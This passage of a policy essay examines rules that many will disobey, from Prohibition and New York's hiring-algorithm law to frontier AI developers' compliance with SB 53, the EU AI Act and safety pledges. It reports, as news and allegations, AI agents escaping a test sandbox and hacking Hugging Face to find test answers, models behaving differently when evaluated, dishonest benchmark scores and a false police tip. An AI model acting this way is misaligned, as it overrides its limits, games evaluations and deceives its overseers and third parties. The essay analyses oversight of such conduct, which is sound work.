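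How much this matters for AI depends on the duty. Suppose a law makes five developers pay €50 million a year between them for an emergency response team, and two refuse. Murphy's argument counts against raising the other three companies' bills from €10 million to nearly €17 million. But testing a dangerous model is more like staying sober before driving than paying into a common fund, and a driver must stay sober however many others drive drunk. A company that obeys may lose sales to one that doesn't, but the people its model might kill never agreed to bear that risk to keep competition fair.

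Fairness is therefore a weak reason to excuse anyone from basic precautions, but a stronger reason not to make careful companies bear the consequences of others' neglect. It also gives parliament a reason to look for ways to spread the burden more evenly.

### Compensation, conditional duties and penalties

A government could pay part of the cost of testing, or favour tested models when it buys software. This would reduce what obedient companies lose, but unless the state raised the money by fining companies that cheat, it would come from taxpayers, who have done nothing wrong. Obedient companies might still resent a rival that cheated and kept its profits.

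If the duty binds each company only once enough of its rivals have accepted it, no company has to obey alone. But a single company that holds out may then free all the others from the duty. That could be tolerable for a rule that developers wait a month before releasing a new model, since the wait may achieve little if one of them releases immediately. It would be a bad way to require safety tests, because testing a model properly reduces the danger from that model whatever the company's rivals do.

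Penalties address the complaint most directly. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that a wrongdoer gains an unfair advantage by ignoring a restraint that others accept, and that punishment takes the advantage away. As in Becker's account of deterrence, the fine has to exceed the gain by enough to allow for the breaches that the regulator misses. Even then, the fine doesn't give the obedient companies back their lost sales, though a right to sue might. American law already lets a company sue for sales it lost to a competitor's false advertising, and a similar right could let companies sue a developer that falsely claims to have run its tests.

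Leaving cheats unpunished can also make other people less willing to obey. Moen describes experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players chose how much money to put into a common pot. Players typically began by contributing about half of what they had, then cut back when they saw others giving less, until hardly anyone contributed. When players could pay to punish those who gave little, contributions rose towards the maximum.

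Moen nevertheless warns that enforcing fair shares can backfire. In December 2001 Boston's fire commissioner, who suspected his firefighters of taking Mondays and Fridays off, replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas Day and New Year's Eve as the year before. He cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the number of sick days they claimed rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the following year. Moen adopts the explanation of the economist Samuel Bowles, who thinks the firefighters felt insulted and so less bound by duty. Firefighters who had always turned up presumably had to cover for more absent colleagues.

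Moen concludes that a government can't use a model of what would be fair if everyone complied to decide how to treat people who don't. They will look for loopholes, and when officials close those, they will find new ones. They may also obey less when officials stop trusting them. But one fire department is weak evidence, and Moen cites research suggesting that large penalties can work where small ones do harm. A company also has less professional pride to hurt than a firefighter does, although its engineers may have a lot. Parliament should probably avoid petty fines for trivial lapses and keep serious penalties for companies that profit by cheating.

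### Officials who ignore their own rules

Governments sometimes break their own laws. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who fails to make law in eight different ways. For example, he keeps his rules secret, demands the impossible, or changes the rules so often that nobody can follow them. Finally he publishes a decent code, but his decisions as a judge bear no relation to it. Fuller said this last attempt lacked "congruence" between official action and declared rule. He thought that a government that publishes rules in effect promises to judge citizens by them. If it breaks this promise completely, he argued, citizens no longer have any reason to feel bound by the rules.

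Hart objected that Fuller's requirements were principles of efficient lawmaking and had little to do with morality, since a competent poisoner follows principles too. Whichever of them is right, a law is a poor guide to conduct if people cannot predict from its text how officials will behave.

Fuller's requirement applies to officials, so disobedience by companies does not in itself violate it. If half the developers break a testing law, officials still act as the law declares when the regulator pursues the offenders, but not when it knows about the breaches and does nothing. The American highway police who seldom stopped drivers going up to ten miles an hour over the limit were an intermediate case. Their practice departed from the posted rule, but drivers knew the margin and could all take advantage of it.

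Selective enforcement is more dangerous, because when nearly everyone is breaking a law, officials can choose whom to punish. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, warned federal prosecutors that the statute books contained so many offences that a prosecutor could pick someone he disliked and then look for a crime to charge him with. If an AI law had hundreds of detailed duties and all five developers broke it in small ways, a government could use those violations to punish any company that had criticised it, and the company could not plead innocence.

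But a regulator that can't pursue every breach can still choose among them by a public standard. It could take the most dangerous breaches first, inspect some companies at random, and watch previous offenders more closely, as in Harrington's scheme. If it publishes these priorities, a company that thinks others have been favoured can ask a court to compare its treatment with theirs. Parliament can help by leaving out minor duties that it doesn't expect anyone to enforce, since a regulator could use any of them as a pretext for singling out a company.

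### Whether seeing one rule broken leads people to break others

People who see one rule broken openly may lose respect for other rules and become readier to break them. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested this with six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, a fence blocked the usual way into a car park. One sign prohibited squeezing through a gap in the fence, and another prohibited locking bicycles to it. When bicycles stood near the fence but were not locked to it, 27 per cent of people went through the gap, compared with 82 per cent when the bicycles were locked to it. In another experiment, an envelope with a five-euro note showing through its window stuck out of a postbox. Thirteen per cent of passers-by stole it when the postbox was clean, and 27 per cent when it had graffiti on it.

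*The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* suggests that people have competing aims, such as behaving properly and feeling good, and that signs of disrespect for any norm weaken the aim of behaving properly. It argues that two other possible reasons for the graffiti's effect, that people thought nobody would catch them or that they were copying others, do not explain why breaking one kind of rule should encourage breaking another.

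Volker (2017) repeated and extended the work with 84 field experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and reported that signs of disorder made less difference than the original study had suggested. There is broader evidence that people copy others' breaches of the same rule. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* mentions laboratory and field studies in which people who saw others cheat on their taxes, share unfairly or shirk became more likely to do the same.

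Misconduct by officials may spread too. The economists Giorgio Gulino and Federico Masera (2023) studied Italian supermarkets where customers scanned their own shopping. After a local corruption scandal, customers were 16 per cent more likely to steal, though the effect lasted only about four days. This gives some support to Fuller's idea that citizens respond to how their government behaves.

Stealing a five-euro note is very different from making a decision that a company's lawyers have spent weeks on. But developers watch their rivals closely, so an unpunished breach by one could well lead others to break the same rule, especially if they were obeying only because they expected everyone to. There is much less reason to think that the breach would make the public less law-abiding, because most people would never see it and the testing law wouldn't apply to them.

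### Alcohol prohibition

Opponents of laws that many will break often cite the American ban on alcohol. The Eighteenth Amendment, in force from January 1920 to December 1933, forbade making, selling and transporting intoxicating drinks. It did not forbid drinking them, so the amount Americans drank measures how well the ban worked, not how far people obeyed it.

Because bootleggers published no sales figures, the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated alcohol consumption from indirect signs, such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They concluded that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then recovered over the next several years to 60 or 70 per cent. By this estimate, Americans were still drinking at least 30 per cent less in the late 1920s, when speakeasies were famous and many people thought the ban was a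 farce.

The ban may not have caused the whole fall. Deaths from cirrhosis had begun to drop before 1920, while many states were passing their own bans and wartime rules restricted brewing. Angela Dills and Miron (2004) estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 per cent. The economists David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka later found that, after repeal, infant mortality rose by a few per cent in counties that allowed alcohol again. So the ban probably improved health somewhat, though by less than the drop in drinking suggests.

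Prohibition's effect on respect for law is hard to measure. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller who had supported the ban, called for its repeal in 1932. He wrote that many of the country's best citizens openly ignored it, and that respect for all law had fallen as a result. Many of his contemporaries agreed, but these were opinions, not measurements, and the crime figures are difficult to interpret because national death counts did not include every state until 1933. The evidence of selective enforcement is stronger. In *The War on Alcohol* (2015), the historian Lisa McGirr shows that police and vigilantes concentrated on immigrants, Black Americans and the poor, while wealthier drinkers had little to fear.

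Prohibition shows that a law can achieve much of its purpose and still be a mistake, in this case because it enriched gangs and officials enforced it more harshly against the poor than the wealthy. It is less useful for predicting how AI regulation would go, because millions of people wanted a drink and saw nothing wrong with buying one, whereas few voters would feel that a duty to test powerful models interfered with their private lives. Unequal enforcement is the problem most likely to recur, since a regulator might fine small companies for late paperwork and leave the largest ones alone.

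### How organisations come to look regulated

Speakeasies were visible, but an office's failure to do what a law intended can look just like success. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures apart from the daily work. A school, their standard example, carefully records who holds a teaching certificate and which pupils belong in which grade, but administrators seldom inspect what happens in the classroom. Everyone assumes in good faith that properly certified teachers are teaching, and the school keeps its reputation without checking whether they are.

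The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left the term largely undefined. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had influenced what the law meant by deciding what compliance looked like.

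This false assurance can leave people worse protected than an obvious gap in the law would. A worker whose employer has no grievance procedure knows to look for a lawyer, while one whose employer has a useless procedure may waste months on it and then face a judge who counts it in the employer's favour. Weak AI rules might also reduce the demand for strong ones.

Such structures sometimes have real effects, though. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular staff or a committee responsible for the result did the most to increase the share of managers who were women or Black, while training sessions did little. An office that an employer sets up for show may also fill with people who believe in its purpose and push for changes their managers never intended. A law that requires paperwork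 may therefore achieve more if it also makes a named person accountable for the outcome the paperwork concerns.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

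The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply fully while using a tool that scores 0.7, as long as it publishes the figure. The law's supporters hoped that publishing the figures would let applicants avoid biased employers and lead employers to buy fairer tools.

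For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

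No one can establish that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether it needs one, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision.

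Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows. It may also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, hiding the report on an obscure page of its website, or keeping a completed audit secret. They call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply, so the law had changed its conduct but left no document for the students to find.

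The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold poor results, because a single violation lasting a full year costs at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth far more. A reader who took the published audits as typical would probably think too well of hiring software.

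In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review judged enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

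Researchers and campaigners already knew that those 32 companies had published audits. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply and missing those that had posted nothing, which created false assurance and was unfair to those that obeyed. An employer that took the law seriously paid for an audit, gave potential litigants evidence and attracted the regulator's attention, all of which another employer could avoid by deciding that the law didn't apply to it.

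The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The department itself seems to have been falsely reassured, since a hotline that loses most complaints will record few. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it could have done so and rarely had.

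Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has also warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. Its largest recent settlement, $131.5 million over the pay of DoorDash's delivery workers, shows that it can act forcefully when it chooses to. The law at least established these duties before the city had officials willing and able to enforce them.

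The law's main weakness is that an employer's silence could mean it doesn't use hiring software, is exempt or is breaking the law, and better inspection would not fix that. The city could require every large employer to file a statement saying whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the law by not filing, and any lie would be on record. Illinois civil rights law has instead, since January 2026, forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever documents they have published, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. That rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but enforcing it still depends on someone discovering the discrimination.

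## What frontier AI developers are required to do and how far they have done it

A parliament debating an AI regulator can look at how well frontier AI developers have kept to the rules and promises that already bind them. The record is short, because the first of these laws took effect in August 2025, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from groups that campaign against them.

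### What the main laws and agreements demand

The European Union's AI Act carries the largest fines. Since August 2025 it has required suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source suppliers have fewer duties. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can order a model off the market.

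For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. The Commission's powers began only on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. More than twenty have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both choices are lawful, but the two companies must then prove their compliance in some other way. The companies that signed did so before anyone could fine them, but they knew when fines would begin, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would do without penalties. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has more than 125 staff but has not had its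 full powers long enough to show how it will use them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also review the framework every year and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, while every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable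 AI*.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An Assembly analysis of the bill shows that legislators reduced this maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, excluded contractors from whistleblower protections, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is several hundred times California's.

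SB 53 makes each company's published safety standard binding on that company but sets no standard of its own. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good detailed rules. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weak part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) likewise describes the law as securing "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified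 compliance. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California still needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

Other states have copied the approach. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies the same model in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes it as an emerging consensus.

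The federal government has resisted that consensus. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for a safety framework or independent checks. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, all of which Attorney General Rob Bonta opposed. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

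One developer, xAI, has also fought state laws in court. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company challenged a California requirement to describe training data, arguing that it destroys trade secrets. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April 2026. Suing is a lawful and open way to resist a rule, and the legislature learns who objects and why. But it also means that companies may end up having to do less than a law's text says.

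### What outsiders can measure

AI companies' voluntary commitments are older than the laws, so researchers have had more time to check them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and marked each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

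A company that scores zero on this scale may still guard its weights well and say nothing about how, because the details could help someone steal them. A high score may reflect only formal compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to say what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't do so, it promised not to develop or release the model. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework by the end of 2025, including nearly all the American companies with the most capable models. Several of the other eight, such as Samsung and IBM, were not training models near the frontier, so the overall compliance rate of 60 per cent understates compliance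 among the most important companies.

The frameworks are thin. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, graded the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from companies leaving out practices that a rival had already written down. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept. These grades, too, cover only the documents, not how the companies behaved.

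The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, assesses nine companies twice a year. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute found in its latest index, as of July 2026, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Anyone can check this kind of finding by comparing two versions of a public document.

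Nobody outside the companies can verify safety tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even a company that honestly publishes every result may give a false picture. Rost compares six existing ways of governing AI, from courtroom software to frontier models, and rates the developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but the testing problem does not depend on them.

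KQED reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that a model had escaped from a test environment. Other developers may have contained their models better, looked less carefully for escapes, or not disclosed the ones they found. Outsiders cannot tell which, just as they cannot tell why some New York employers posted no audits of their hiring software. Judging developers by the number of known incidents therefore makes those that report them look worse.

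### Late and missing reports

xAI was late with its framework. At the deadline in February 2025 it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and the full version appeared in August, six months late. This account comes from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, who writes on behalf of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and accuses them of violations. The dates are public and easy to verify. xAI suffered no formal penalty, since the promise had none attached.

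The complaints against Google concern reports on particular models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that the first release had been experimental, that the model had been rigorously checked, including by outside testers, and that it was honouring its commitments. Whether the delay broke the promise depends on whether a model that the public can use counts as "released" when its maker labels it an experiment, and no one had the authority to decide that.

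A second dispute began on 12 February 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch.

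A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the upgrade, which would mean the public used the model for seven days before its report existed. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. If Google ran the further evaluations before the upgrade, it did the most important work and failed only to publish it in time.

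### Models released despite a company's own rules

xAI's August 2025 framework contained an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. That seems right, and an exemption announced after the result deserves little credit in any case. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 per cent. The company may have made its models more honest, or it may have aimed for a score just under the line, and the figure alone does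 not settle which.

This is the clearest breach in the public record because xAI wrote a number into its rule and then published the score. If xAI had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" dishonesty, critics could have alleged only a difference of opinion.

A dispute over OpenAI's safety policy shows how much room looser wording leaves for interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as having "High" cybersecurity ability. Its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, attached safeguards to that level, including some against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later conceded there that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the misalignment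 safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Since 2026, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law under SB 53. The Midas Project, a campaigning group, accused OpenAI of doing this. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied with the law. The accusation is unproven, and OpenAI's reading of its own framework is at least arguable. Before SB 53, a dispute about what a company meant by its own policy would have gone no further. The attorney general could now take it to court, although only after the model is on sale.

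### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for some years the strictest published by any major developer. It committed the company to put matching safeguards in place, or stop, if a model reached a given level of ability. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause when it could not meet its safety thresholds. The company did not break that commitment while it was in force.

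Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the withdrawal of the promise to *Time* by saying that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, wrote that it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them would have meant a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. He does not think the company gave in to that pressure. If he is right about the incentive, a strict promise can bias the tests it depends on, and withdrawing it openly may be less harmful than keeping it and distorting the results. But the public lost an assurance just as it was becoming harder for the company to keep.

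SB 53 did not prevent the change. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Anthropic said its older policy would continue as a voluntary statement of best practice, which might go beyond what regulators require. Gallagher objects that the legally binding framework is much less detailed than the voluntary policy and ties no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Even a company that had filed its stricter policy could have weakened it later, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

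A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. xAI's numerical threshold exposed it to an accusation that it would have avoided with a vaguer rule, and after January 2026 the same lapse could also have led to a fine. Gallagher argues that laws built on self-written rules will converge on the weakest rules. Two documents from one company are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the incentive is real, and the only thing in SB 53 that counteracts it is the risk of embarrassment.

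### The attack that nobody had to report

The most serious incident known so far did not breach SB 53's reporting duty. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. KQED reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their sealed-off test environment to the outside. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hundreds of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

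State officials discussed the attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure someone or do catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation. This attack injured nobody and began inside an evaluation. So a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents that break into another company and still have a perfect compliance record. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

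The public's information therefore came from the two companies and from investigators whom OpenAI admitted. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a detailed account in August. Mission Local reports that they had agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about OpenAI's own conduct.

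An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Senator Scott Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have applied to the attack, but he is not neutral, since he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and nobody can know how the law would have worked. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

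### The lawsuits

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies while telling the public its safeguards were strong. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims.

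OpenAI argues that the state has singled it out. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents.

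Bonta bases his two claims on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he can challenge conduct that SB 53 does not make reportable. He is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The sum could be far larger, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. But he probably has more to gain from his other requests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones.

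Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI, under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the executives' own warnings about catastrophe. It also cites press reports of incidents at more than one developer, such as an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. These too are allegations. They support OpenAI's point that the problem is common to the industry, but not the conclusion that nobody should answer for it.

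California has also begun to provide for the checks that SB 53 lacks. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two laws signed in September 2026 set up a register of AI auditors and a higher tier of state-approved ones. The laws do not require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their liability. Newsom then ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines and to consider placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

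### Which duties the companies keep

Frontier developers mostly do what takes little effort and is easy to see. The leading American companies have published safety frameworks, most have signed the European code, and they generally issue a report with a major model, though sometimes weeks late. They are much worse at keeping promises that would hold back a product. xAI released a model in breach of its own rule, OpenAI and Google settled doubtful points in favour of release, and four companies softened their promises to pause before those promises could constrain them much. There are exceptions. For example, KQED reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped from its test environment and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub. There is no reliable compliance rate for duties performed out of sight, such as guarding model weights or running tests properly.

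The evidence is too weak to show that companies keep legal duties better than promises, although the plainest breach, xAI's, concerned a promise. The laws largely require what the companies had already promised, so a high rate of publication since January 2026 would prove little about the laws' effect. That period is also short, and no court has tested the one well-known accusation under SB 53. Companies may have responded to the law partly by promising less in the documents that it makes binding.

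Law has made a more visible difference to what the authorities can find out. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and by mid-November he had a count of more than 80 losses of control. He complains that the company otherwise sent him mainly published material and redacted letters, and refused to describe all the incidents. He can ask a judge to compel an answer, which nobody could have done under the Seoul commitments.

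## Which rules for AI developers are worth having under partial obedience

Despite the developers' mixed record, parliament can accept some rules and reject others. Rules differ in how much of their value they lose when one company disobeys, from very little to almost all of it.

### A combined test

A rule is worth making if

B + E + S > C,

and if no other design would leave a larger surplus. B is the harm the rule prevents at the level of compliance that parliament expects from that design, after subtracting any harm it displaces. E is the rule's expressive value. S is the value of its effect on later rules, which may be negative. C is the cost, including the regulator's budget, what companies spend on obeying, the useful work they give up, and the damage from false assurance.

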